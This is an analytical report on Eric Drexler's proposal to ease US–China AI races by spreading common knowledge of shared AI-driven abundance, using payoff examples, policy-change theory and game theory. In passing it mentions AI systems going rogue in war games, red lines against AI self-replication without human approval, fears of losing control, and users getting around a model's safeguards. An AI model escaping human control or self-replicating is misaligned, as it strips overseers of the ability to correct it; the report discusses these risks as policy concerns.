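# Spreading shared understanding of abundant futures as a strategy for easing AI races

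## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In an AI race, states or companies speed up their development of artificial intelligence (AI) and accept more risk because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed easing such races by spreading a shared understanding of how much rivals could all gain from AI. He expects advanced AI to expand what economies can produce so much that rival powers would all do better to share the gains than to gamble on taking everything. He thinks leaders would make safer choices if they understood this beforehand and knew that their rivals did too. He presented the idea at a London conference in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and since 2024 he has developed it in a series of online essays called *AI Prospects*.

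### Why a race makes caution costly

A laboratory with no close rival can spend six months testing a new system before putting it to use and lose only the time. If a rival is close behind, the laboratory may also lose its lead, and whatever it or its government expects the lead to bring. Testing looks even less worthwhile if the laboratory believes the rival will skip the tests, because an untested system will then be put to use anyway. A careful developer can therefore conclude that its safest option is to hurry and stay in front. The rival can reason the same way, so both may end up taking risks that neither would take alone, even if neither is reckless or hostile.

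Time's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that Bob may be about to sprint, and that although sprinting might break the ice, he would at least do it more carefully than Bob.

Political leaders have placed a very high value on leading in AI. The second Trump administration wrote in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power", and Vladimir Putin warned in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites both remarks in *AI and Grand Strategy* as signs of a conventional wisdom that an AI arms race will define the century. If leaders believe anything like this, losing looks intolerable. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler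 (2025) argues that a state that thinks it is losing, rightly or wrongly, may see the loss as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. A clear lead would then endanger the leading state too, even if its AI software worked properly.

It is unclear whether racing to build AI benefits even the racer. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* states the case for speed as a "race thesis", which holds that trying to build AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage is America's best bet for its values to prevail, even if rivals react badly. The objection is that an effort that looks worthwhile in isolation can leave a country worse off once its rivals have responded. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes how people behave from what the situation rewards. If all the prizes are for checkers, chess champions are not really in a chess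 tournament, however hard they play chess. Drexler doubts that any power can be confident of winning, because researchers work partly in secret, new algorithms upset forecasts based on computing power, and governments do not know what their rivals have already stolen (Chinese hackers were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone noticed).

Some people in the AI race would apparently like help slowing down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported in his newsletter in 2026 that about 1,337 employees had asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. This is little evidence of what governments want, but it is consistent with the idea that the speed of the race depends partly on how competitors view one another.

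### The picture of AI behind the proposal

In 2018 Drexler was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, working on the report *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, which Slate Star Codex reviewed in *Book Review*. In a second talk at the London conference, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a task in bounded time with bounded resources, as a translation program does. Earlier writers on superintelligence had tended to imagine a single agent with its own goals. Research and development is also a set of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it, and in time the collection includes the service of developing new services. This gives the collection the generality that others look for in one all-purpose mind. Drexler's account still includes agents,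 as products that people use for particular jobs.

The picture of AI as a resource matters here because it leaves people in charge. If AI is a resource, the large questions concern what governments and firms do with it, so the task is to change their motives towards one another. The argument about payoffs requires only that AI multiplies output and stays under its owners' control. Drexler assumes that control. He argues in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* that superintelligence must be steerable "or nothing else matters", so planners may as well work on the futures in which someone has solved that problem. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his essays, lists questions he mostly leaves aside, including what happens where people want agents after all. The proposal offers less to a reader who thinks loss of control is likely, though a slower race would at least leave more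 time to prevent it.

### What abundance would change

When two parties divide a fixed stock of resources, whatever one gains the other loses. Even modest growth makes room for Pareto-preferred outcomes, which leave at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopian" for a stronger kind of outcome, a reachable future that almost every party today would strongly prefer to the present. His 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, illustrates the difference with a thousandfold expansion of resources, and "abundance" here means growth on roughly that scale.

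Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 units of resources and value them logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same to them however much they already have. If the total grows by 50%, an even split raises each party's utility by 0.41 (using natural logarithms). A party that takes 90% of the total instead gains 0.59 more than an even split would give it, which more than doubles its gain, and its rival drops from 0.5 units to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold, an even split raises each party's utility by 6.91. Taking 90% still adds 0.59, but the loser now ends up with 200 times what it had.

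The extra reward for greed is the same in both cases, but a greedy party puts more at risk when growth is larger. Drexler argued in 2018 that greed brings risk because it provokes conflicts that a fairer aim would not. Suppose a grab for 90% either succeeds or ends in a conflict that leaves the party with its original 0.5 units. With 50% growth, the grab beats a guaranteed even split if it succeeds more than about 41% of the time. With thousandfold growth, it has to succeed more than 92% of the time, and a more destructive conflict would raise that figure further. The comparison assumes that the even split is really on offer.

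Drexler's argument requires decision-makers to face the expansion as, in effect, one large step. At the 3.5% a year that he gives as typical of the world economy, output takes about twelve years to grow by half and two centuries to grow a thousandfold, and no government plans that far ahead. Faster growth alone is not enough, because the result also depends on how far ahead leaders look. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth multiply to nearly a thousandfold, but leaders who looked only one round ahead would face the small case, with its strong temptation to grab, every time.

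He also admits that the logarithm does not quite capture what he means. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about doubling it, and less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million, although a logarithmic scale rates the two doublings as equal. So part of the argument rests on a psychological claim about how people today view enormous gains, which the algebra cannot settle.

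### What abundance would leave alone

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on the first two years of the series, Drexler writes, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." States face a security dilemma, in which the steps one takes to defend itself make another feel threatened, and wealth does not prevent this. Drexler's remedy is defensive stability, a military balance in which each side can defend itself and neither gains by attacking. He thinks that AI-driven industry could build and verify the necessary defences very quickly. But this is a separate claim about weapons and inspection, and it could be wrong even if he is right about abundance.

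The scores that Drexler assigns in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) show how the two problems are related. Two powers that both cooperate get 95 each. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the dominator gets 100 and its victim −100. If both seek domination, each could end up at either extreme. Dominating a cooperative rival is worth only five points more than cooperating with it, which reflects the argument that abundance leaves little to gain from domination. But a power that cooperates with a rival seeking domination ends up 195 points worse off than if both had cooperated. Leaders could accept everything Drexler says about abundance and still keep arming for fear of that outcome. He writes that informed and rational states would choose cooperation "with mutual confidence", and on these numbers their choice depends heavily on that confidence.

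People also fight over things other than resources. Drexler grants that his model captures only one facet of conflict, and that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear now drive wars with considerable independence from any contest for land. Growth also cannot give everyone high status. He expects rising living standards to soften the struggle for status somewhat, but he calls the value that people place on power over others "problematic". In a note to the scores above, he concedes that a gap of five points may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred national soil. This concession matters because his 2018 example of a quarrel that abundance would make absurd was fighting over resources in the South China Sea, where the claimants also care about security and national pride.

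### From interests to beliefs

Even if two powers would gain most by sharing, this could make no difference, because leaders act on the future they expect. A government that expects ordinary growth will plan for the 50% case even if the thousandfold case is coming. Drexler likewise writes in the 2024 essay that AI could reshape incentives "provided that these prospects and their implications are understood in advance", and in the prospectus for *AI Prospects* he describes options that could become real "if widely understood". This report examines that claim about understanding, which assumes that abundance changes interests.

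Drexler argues for spreading understanding in advance because leaders in a hurry will adopt whatever policies somebody has already worked out. He partly agrees that leaders will notice abundance anyway once factories start to multiply their output. In 2018 he predicted that reality would eventually deliver a "hard shove" and discredit business as usual, but he argues that such a shove would not supply new policies to replace the old ones. A state may also make its most dangerous choices while abundance is still a forecast.

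A more sceptical reader could think that advance understanding is not enough, because forces other than beliefs about the future determine what states do. Drexler has less of an answer to this. He names institutional inertia and lack of trust as obstacles, and hopes that mounting danger will overcome them.

He thinks leaders currently overlook cooperation more than they reject it. They regard a secure peace between AI powers as technically impossible, so they see only a choice between racing and submitting. In 2018 he described the wider problem using the Overton window, the range of ideas that a community will discuss seriously at a given time. He said there was no overlap between the technologies that officials found credible and those that physics and engineering make realistic. He suggested starting with less extreme examples that raise the same issues, such as very cheap solar power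 instead of energy on the scale of the solar system.

Drexler does not set out his proposal as a numbered chain. But the 2018 talk and the scenario that Drexler sketches in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) imply five steps between an idea and a safer world:

1. Analysts prepare the idea. They work out what abundance would allow and which arrangements could suit, in Drexler's examples, the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor.
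2. The idea spreads among advisers and officials, partly through unofficial talks between rival states and through contingency plans.
3. It becomes common knowledge, so that each side understands it and knows that the other does.
4. Preferences shift. Leaders come to prefer a secure share of very large gains to a chance of dominance.
5. Decisions change. Governments accept limits, inspections or a turn towards defensive weapons, over the resistance of institutions that they built for competition.

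The steps need not come at an even pace. In Drexler's scenario, the idea stays in contingency plans until mounting uncertainty forces governments to rethink their strategies, late in the race but before a crisis. The last two steps then follow quickly. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls the approach "strategic judo" because Drexler wants to shape the situation so that governments push towards good outcomes for their own reasons, rather than pressing them to be good. The same guide asks what concrete actions would count as steps towards a Paretotopian world, and Drexler's essays give little detail on this.

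The five steps together are also less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), the whole plan would succeed about a third of the time. Drexler dislikes this way of thinking. He says that odds are for spectators, and that participants should look for the conditions of success and try to bring them about. That is fair advice for someone already committed to the work, but anyone still deciding whether to give it money or years needs at least a rough idea of which step is most likely to fail.

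## How would the idea reach governments, and why start early?

Drexler wants to introduce governments to the idea of abundance through the milder examples he suggested in 2018, because an adviser who opened a planning meeting with the technologies Drexler expects would persuade few people. He called the milder examples plausible, and officials should find it reasonable to discuss them as a contingency. Policies developed for them should also suit the more powerful technologies he expects.

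### Milder assumptions

Officials who would not discuss superintelligent AI services will discuss very wide use of high-end AI. They already worry about automation because of jobs, so discussions can focus on automation instead of factories limited only by the laws of physics. A military planner can talk about moving some way towards absolute defensive stability, even though the absolute version sounds fanciful.

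These substitutes keep most of the force of the argument about shared gains. In Drexler's two-party example, with 50% growth, an attempt to grab 90% has to succeed 41% of the time to beat an even split. That threshold rises to about 80% for a tenfold expansion and 92% for a thousandfold one. Most of the change in incentives therefore comes from the first tenfold increase, which officials may find much easier to imagine than a thousandfold one.

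Drexler has a personal reason to care about credibility. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he recalls that a 2006 report by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences examined an analysis of atomically precise manufacturing, the technology he is best known for. The committee endorsed the physical principles and called for a research programme, but political opposition was strong and people forgot the study. Drexler took part in this dispute, but if his account is right, even a favourable expert review did little to change what officials would discuss.

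Officials believe in the power of AI much more readily now than they did in 2018. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that people have badly misjudged how fast the Overton window moves. His example is the Trump administration, which had treated AI licensing as anathema but then ordered a stop to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because it worried that users could get around the safeguards. The administration changed its mind quickly, but only about danger. An official can come to believe that AI is powerful enough to threaten the power grid without considering how a thousandfold expansion would affect relations with China.

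### Advisers, unofficial talks and plans in a drawer

Drexler expects understanding to spread through networks of analysts and advisers. An analyst applies the framework, an adviser finds the result and traces its source, and a decision-maker then asks better questions because someone nearby has better answers. He says this doesn't require a receptive political environment. While governments continue to compete, lower-level planners can work out options that their leaders need not endorse and may never have asked for. In 2018 he imagined officials telling such planners that it was nice they were thinking about these things and that the government might take their advice if the strange events ever happened, a response he counts as progress.

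In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler divides the preparatory work into technical studies of defence and verification, political studies of how national interests might shift, and "multilateral bridge-building", which means promoting the idea among the people who shape strategic thinking in rival governments. The usual method is track-two diplomacy, in which experts and former officials of rival states talk unofficially. They can explore a concession without committing anyone to it, and a government can disown them if the talks go badly. Drexler wants the participants to draft agreements, so that diplomats have a text to start from when their governments suddenly want one. He is encouraged by Cold War arms control, in which networks of scientists linked the two sides.

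The closest equivalent in AI is probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in 2023 and brings together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The dialogues show that eminent Western and Chinese scientists can agree on a text, though they have agreed mostly about dangers. That may be easier for scientists who share a worry about losing control of AI than discussing how to divide the gains would be for strategists. It is also hard to trace any government decision to their statements. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June 2026 of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, some months before the two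 governments announced an official dialogue.

Drexler identifies a weakness in the plan to spread understanding through advisers. He writes that complex ideas that spread casually "almost always round to false", because they lose their qualifications and critics then rightly reject the simplified version. Here that version would probably be "AI will make everyone rich, so there is nothing to fight over", which leaves out his whole argument about security. Any competent defence official would quickly dismiss it. Drexler would rather reach a few careful readers, which protects the argument but makes the plan depend on who those readers are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, notes that officials choose their advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. If so, a careful reader may have good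 answers but no access to the officials who need them.

### The late change of course

Drexler does not ask governments to stop racing now, because he thinks that proposing to reverse current trends would be unrealistic. He sketches a scenario in four stages:

1. *Preparing the ground.* Studies of AI-enabled defence stimulate new strategic thinking, unofficial talks turn up unexpected common ground, and detailed contingency plans take shape inside institutions. AI systems help to draft proposals that suit different interests and bureaucratic cultures.
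2. *Tipping point.* Mounting uncertainty forces governments to reassess their strategies. The earlier talks supply the terms for official negotiations, and the contingency plans grow into a new consensus. Security establishments embrace the change because they get the job of developing the new defensive systems.
3. *Strategic transformation.* Urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine. Verification allows the first confidence-building steps, and AI-driven industry lets the powers change their forces quickly and together.
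4. *A new equilibrium.* The great powers keep their autonomy, and the conflicts they have not resolved no longer threaten anyone's existence.

He thinks the change in military forces might take years rather than decades, and that in realistic versions of the scenario it could take only months. Preparing for the slow version includes most of the work needed to prepare for the fast one.

The strategy depends most on its second stage, which Drexler explains least. Leaders already race without knowing who would win, so it is not obvious why more uncertainty would change their minds. A government that does not know what its rival is building may well decide to build more of everything. In 2018, Drexler predicted a more definite "hard shove", in which AI would be visibly on the verge of explosive growth and experts would be telling everyone to look. Leaders would learn about abundance directly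 from that kind of shock. Mounting military uncertainty would only make clear that they were in danger, and someone would still have to tell them what there was to gain.

The change could also come too late. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games about the arrival of very powerful AI, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the nations in them fairly often agree to shut AI down everywhere, though not in most games. They usually agree only after a superintelligent system has gone rogue, which is too late to help. The games are weak evidence about governments, since the players are volunteers in a world that the organisers designed. But the results suggest that people who think a sudden US-Chinese agreement is psychologically impossible may be wrong, and that Drexler's target of "late in the game, but before a crisis" could be hard to hit.

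### What theories of policy change predict

The economist Milton Friedman held that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on which ideas are already available. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites him to explain why the AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for a crisis that has not happened. This reasoning is very close to Drexler's view of preparation. But Friedman was an advocate describing how advocates succeed, and his rule is hard to test because after any large reform, somebody can point to an earlier event and call it the crisis. The rule also doesn't predict which of several available ideas will be adopted.

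John Kingdon, a political scientist, developed a more detailed theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on more than 200 interviews with people in and around the American federal government. He found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Occasionally they come together and open what he called a policy window. An advocate with a proposal ready can then get it adopted, but the window soon closes. Meanwhile, specialists keep discussing ideas for years, which gets people used to them. On this theory, an election could open a window just as a disaster could, and Drexler's advisers would need to be close to people in power during the few months when it was open.

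Kingdon studied American health and transport policy. Scholars have since applied his theory to many other subjects, but it explains past changes better than it predicts new ones. It also implies that rivals can reach an agreement only when windows are open in both capitals at once. If a window opened in each capital one year in five, independently, both would be open only one year in 25. A shock that frightened both governments would improve those odds, which is one reason to expect any agreement to follow such a shock.

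Jeffrey Legro's *Rethinking the World* (2005) comes closest to this question because it examines why great powers change their basic ideas about how to deal with the rest of the world. Legro argues that such a change requires two things. First, people must follow the old idea and see bad results that it led them not to expect. Then a single prominent replacement must be ready and must seem to work early on. His best-known case is the American tradition of staying out of European power politics, which survived the First World War but not the Second. The United States went against the tradition in 1917, and disappointment with the results made the tradition look wise. Before Pearl Harbor, the country mostly kept to the tradition, but Japan attacked anyway.

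If Legro is right, a crisis could as easily hurt Drexler's proposal as help it. An AI disaster during an all-out race might discredit racing, but the same disaster after one side broke a partial truce would probably discredit truces for a generation. Legro's theory rests on a modest number of historical cases, and it is easier to say that an idea has visibly failed once everyone has abandoned it. Still, his account of preparation is more demanding than Friedman's, because people have to be able to blame the failure on the old policy and agree on what comes next.

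### The case for starting early

Governments take years to negotiate treaties and build institutions, and faster AI would not necessarily speed them up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of events squeezed into ten years, in which the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide in twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. People who have to decide that quickly can use only what they already know, so anything they need to understand about shared gains has to reach them earlier.

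Early rules can also last a long time. The paper notes that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If AI improves gradually, there may never be a single event that makes everyone take notice, so the shock Drexler relies on might not come. The paper suggests agreeing beforehand on a trigger for using the prepared plans, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers.

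The paper's most distinctive argument is that rivals may accept fairer terms while they do not know who will win. This is called a "veil of ignorance", after the philosophical idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. The United States and China could in principle agree today that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but this reason to share disappears once one of them has won.

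Drexler's logarithmic example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose resources grow a thousandfold and the loser of a race keeps the half-unit it has today, an assumption that favors racing. A guaranteed 20% is then better than gambling for the whole unless the gambler's chance of winning is above 79%. If resources grew by only 50%, a 20% share would leave a party worse off than it is now, and it would refuse. The veil argument therefore depends on abundance and on the parties believing in it.

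By the same numbers, fair terms appear to remain available for quite a long time. An even split beats the gamble until one side thinks its chance of winning is above 91%. A state that puts its chances at 95% should still settle for a guaranteed 68% of the total. As a leader emerges, the terms get worse for the other side, but a deal is still possible. Talks would fail if both sides were 95% confident, because each would then hold out for 68%. Both sides could well be overconfident. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably think time is on their side, while the United States has more computing power and the leading AI companies.

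I think enforcement is the larger difficulty for any such bargain, because a state that signs before the outcome is known has to trust its rival to keep its promise afterwards. The Forethought paper acknowledges that making these commitments credible is "very challenging" and expresses hope that AI will help.

Positions also harden inside countries. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep the option open. According to the paper, restrictions that haven't been adopted by then will probably come too late.

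### Why early arguments fall flat

Advocates of AI safety have already tried persuading governments early, and it went badly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that for several years people like him expected AI to reshape all of policy, while most policymakers saw something closer to the latest consumer app. He runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the matter, but he admits that the policymakers had a point. Nobody knew what form the effects would take, and good policies would have been hard to design even with the will to act. Anthropic had the same trouble with its voluntary safety rules. When it fixed a list of requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that turned out to matter little could easily take up 95% of the effort, while the list missed some of the largest risks.

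He and his allies therefore asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs. Drexler's contingency plans also keep options open, since a government can revise a plan more easily than a law. But the plans are just as vulnerable to bad guesses about what AI will look like.

The argument for sharing can survive considerable doubt about abundance, at least on paper. In Drexler's example, a leader who is certain of 50% growth would find a grab for a 90% share worthwhile if it had at least a 41% chance of success. If the leader gives thousandfold growth one chance in ten and otherwise expects 50%, that threshold rises to 64%. But a leader who gives an outlandish prospect one chance in ten may leave it out of the plan instead of doing this calculation, particularly if the concessions would lose votes before the next election and the gains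 would arrive after it.

Governments can also easily agree with a distant prospect. They can declare that AI should benefit all humanity without giving up any chips or weapons. Drexler's approach is vulnerable to this kind of agreement without commitment because it requires so little of leaders at first. A ministry that files a contingency plan may intend to use it or may only want to placate its author, and outsiders can't tell which for years.

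According to Amodei, evidence finally changed minds. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that advanced models posed serious risks to cybersecurity, the public had turned against unregulated AI, and policymakers became unusually open to acting. This fits Friedman's and Kingdon's accounts well. It is less encouraging for Drexler, because Amodei had a different plan ready. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and economic benefits among its members, denies chips to adversaries, and makes membership so attractive that, ideally, the whole world eventually joins. That plan includes abundance as a reward for joining, but a Chinese official could reasonably read the rest as a plan to win the race.

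### Plans that lead with danger

Other groups have begun drafting agreements before any government wants them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and stages for reaching that agreement. It concedes that nobody will implement the agreement tomorrow. Drexler hopes track-two talks will produce this sort of document, though the case for this one rests on avoiding catastrophe.

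The most detailed effort is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Each side inspects the other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the two governments would locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project running on the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on making more powerful systems safe.

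Plan A also addresses enforcement. If the agreement collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing. In one version, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the rival could disable them without killing anyone or starting a world war. But Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it did, he sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

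The scenario depicts an abundant future. The economy grows so fast that governments cap it at one doubling a year, and a dividend supports the many Americans who no longer have jobs. But when 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo why an American security official should want the deal, he talked about losing control of AI, domestic dictatorship and a third world war. His reasons for China to want it were the danger of the technology and the likelihood that China would lose the race. Astral Codex Ten's author, who contributed some of the writing, thinks the key insight is a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". But he also calls it a coincidence that the safest path was so rich, and says the rest of the team was mainly trying to figure out how to keep people alive.

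So Plan A tests Drexler's ideas about preparation much more than those about motive. If governments adopted it out of fear, that would show that a ready plan can matter, but it would reveal little about whether the prospect of abundance makes rivals more willing to share. Fear may well persuade governments more easily than abundance, since they can see cyberattacks but not yet a thousandfold larger economy. But an agreement that rests only on fear could weaken once the danger seemed under control, unless the parties had another reason to keep it.

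Even a well-prepared plan will have to compete with other proposals. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, so a deal with China may not occur to them as a response to public anger about AI. He thought a presidential candidate might promise to take over the AI companies instead. He argued that as proposals become more dramatic, the simplest one wins, and voters can understand a takeover without reading about chip verification.

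## Why must each side know what the other side believes?

Suppose Drexler's advisers, in private briefings, convince the leaders of both the United States and China that a fair share of an enormous expansion is worth more than a gamble on taking everything. Both may still race, because neither knows that the other has changed his mind. A leader who slows down without knowing whether his rival shares his view risks leaving his country at the mercy of a power that kept going.

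### Private belief and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with students who have each heard that their instructor will be late. Each student may think she is the only one who knows until somebody says it aloud to the group.

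The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969). Nobody can think through an infinite series of beliefs, so Lewis looked for a finite basis from which people could derive as much of the series as they needed. His basis is a public event that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that the event happened.
2. The event gives everyone reason to believe that all the others have reason to believe it happened.
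3. The event gives everyone reason to believe the fact in question.

People must also reason in similar ways from similar background information, and know that they do. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because a group can satisfy these conditions and still be wrong. Abundance is a forecast, so two governments could at most have common belief in it.

Robert Aumann, an economist, gave a mathematical definition in 1976. He listed the possible states of the world and asked which of them each person could tell apart. Take three possible states:

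- *State 1.* China's leaders reject the argument for sharing.
- *State 2.* They accept it, and the Americans don't know.
- *State 3.* They accept it, and American spies have found out without the Chinese noticing.

In state 3, both governments know that China accepts the argument. But the Chinese can't tell state 3 from state 2, and in state 2 the Americans couldn't rule out state 1, where China does not accept it. Aumann counts a fact as common knowledge only if it holds in every state that such a chain of doubts can reach, so China's acceptance is not common knowledge.

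Announcing something that everyone already knows can change what people do. In an old puzzle, several people eat spare ribs and two of them get sauce on their faces. Each can see every face but her own, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on her face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring. A diner who saw only clean faces would have wiped her own then, so each messy diner realises that the other must also see a messy face, which can only be her own. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither would have worked this out, however often the bell rang. A joint declaration that AI could make both countries rich might be useful in the same way, even if every official already believed it.

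### How much confidence does cooperation take?

Read literally, the scores in Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* favour domination. Against a cooperator, seeking domination earns 100 and cooperating earns 95. Against a rival that seeks domination, seeking it too earns an uncertain "±100?", while cooperating earns a certain −100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Common knowledge of these scores would only confirm each side's reasons to race.

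Common knowledge could even do harm. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who would both gain by helping each other harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later refuses to help first, because she knows her neighbour is rational and will have no reason to return the favour. If she had known less about him, she might have helped. *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000), a survey of the theory, likewise finds that common knowledge is essential for solving coordination problems but can have negative effects where interests conflict.

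Drexler's five-point gap shrinks, however, if a bid for dominance might fail. If failure is valued at −100, each percentage point of risk lowers the bid's expected value by two points. Against a cooperative rival, cooperation is therefore better once the chance of failure exceeds 2.5%. This makes the situation an assurance game, in which each power prefers to cooperate if and only if it is confident enough that the other will.

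How confident they need to be depends on numbers that Drexler doesn't supply. This illustration assumes that a bid for dominance against a cooperator fails 20% of the time, making it worth 60 on average, and that mutual racing is worth 0, the midpoint of his range. It also assumes that a cooperator who faces such a bid gets −100 whether or not the bid succeeds.

| Your choice | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
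|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95 | −100 |
| Seek domination | 60 | 0 |

If the rival cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 95*p* − 100(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 60*p*. Cooperating is better only when *p* is above 100/135, or about 74%. If the gain from mutual cooperation rose from 95 to 150 and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to 53%. Greater abundance can therefore reduce how much trust each side needs, provided that the prize for a lone winner doesn't grow as well.

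Greater security would also lower the threshold. Cooperation would need only 59% confidence if better defences cut the loss from betrayal from 100 to 50, or if leaders came to value mutual racing at −50 instead of 0. So the defensive weapons that Drexler recommends and the warnings of disaster that motivate Plan A improve the odds of cooperation in much the same way as a larger shared gain.

Beliefs about beliefs matter because the rival faces the same threshold. An American president has to estimate how likely China's leaders are to accept the argument for sharing and, if they accept it, how likely they are to trust the United States enough to act on it. If he puts each at 80%, the chance that China cooperates is 64%, and he should race. He would need to put each at about 86% to justify cooperating. China's trust also depends on what its leaders think the president believes about them.

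Some people doubt that the AI race can become an assurance game. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post by act65, argues that the race is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing starts out as one too, but the fishery shrinks, the fleets meet again every season, and in time everyone can see that no one gains by cheating anymore. An AI lead doesn't shrink with use, rivals mostly can't see it, and there may be only one round. The post adds that the prize for winning doesn't have to be real, as long as leaders believe in it. But it allows that the game could change if racers are likely to lose control of what they build, because the prize for racing then collapses. For that to happen, the racers must all know this and know that the others know it.

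On Drexler's scores, this disagreement is about whether leaders think a bid for dominance would succeed more than 97.5% of the time. Few sober planners would claim such odds against a rival with nuclear weapons. A leader who wants dominance for its own sake would accept more risk. If he valued cooperation at only 60, he would keep racing against a cooperator unless he put the risk of failure above 20%.

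### How close to common knowledge is close enough?

Rival governments exchange assurances through diplomats, hotlines and visiting professors, and neither can be sure how the other received the last message. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a very long exchange of this kind may achieve nothing.

In the encyclopedia's version of his game, Lizzi and Joanna want to eat together at whichever of two restaurants their favourite chef is working in that night. They each get 2 if they meet him, nothing if they miss him, and −4 for going alone to restaurant B, where parking is very expensive. Only Lizzi knows where he is. If he is at B, she e-mails Joanna, and their computers then automatically confirm receipt, confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

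Rubinstein proved that neither of them should ever go to B, however many messages arrive. The proof, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, begins with the case in which Joanna hears nothing. She goes to A, because the chef is probably there. If Lizzi has sent her message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message got through. Lizzi therefore thinks that Joanna has probably heard nothing and will go to A, so she goes there too. Joanna reasons the same way about her own last confirmation, and the argument repeats for each further message. A more reliable network doesn't help, because the chance of loss affects both explanations almost equally.

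*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists with more realistic timing and in larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. Yet hardly anyone would behave this way. Rubinstein thought that someone who had seen seventeen messages go through would surely go to B. The philosopher Harvey Lederman argues that the puzzle depends on both players being perfectly rational and having common knowledge that they are. If each thinks the other might go to B after a few messages, they can coordinate without common knowledge. Diplomats are probably closer to Lederman's players than to Rubinstein's, but they do worry about whether the last message got through.

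Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered a more practical standard in 1989. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks this, and so on. In the example based on Drexler's scores, cooperation becomes possible if it is common *p*-belief, with *p* at 74% or more, that both sides accept the argument. It isn't certain, because two powers that expect each other to race will still race.

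Lizzi and Joanna would do better with fewer messages. Lizzi needs to be only two-thirds sure that Joanna will come to B. If the computers sent no confirmations, a single e-mail with a better than two-thirds chance of arriving would be enough, because Lizzi wouldn't worry about a missing reply. One well-attended announcement may therefore achieve more than months of private reassurance.

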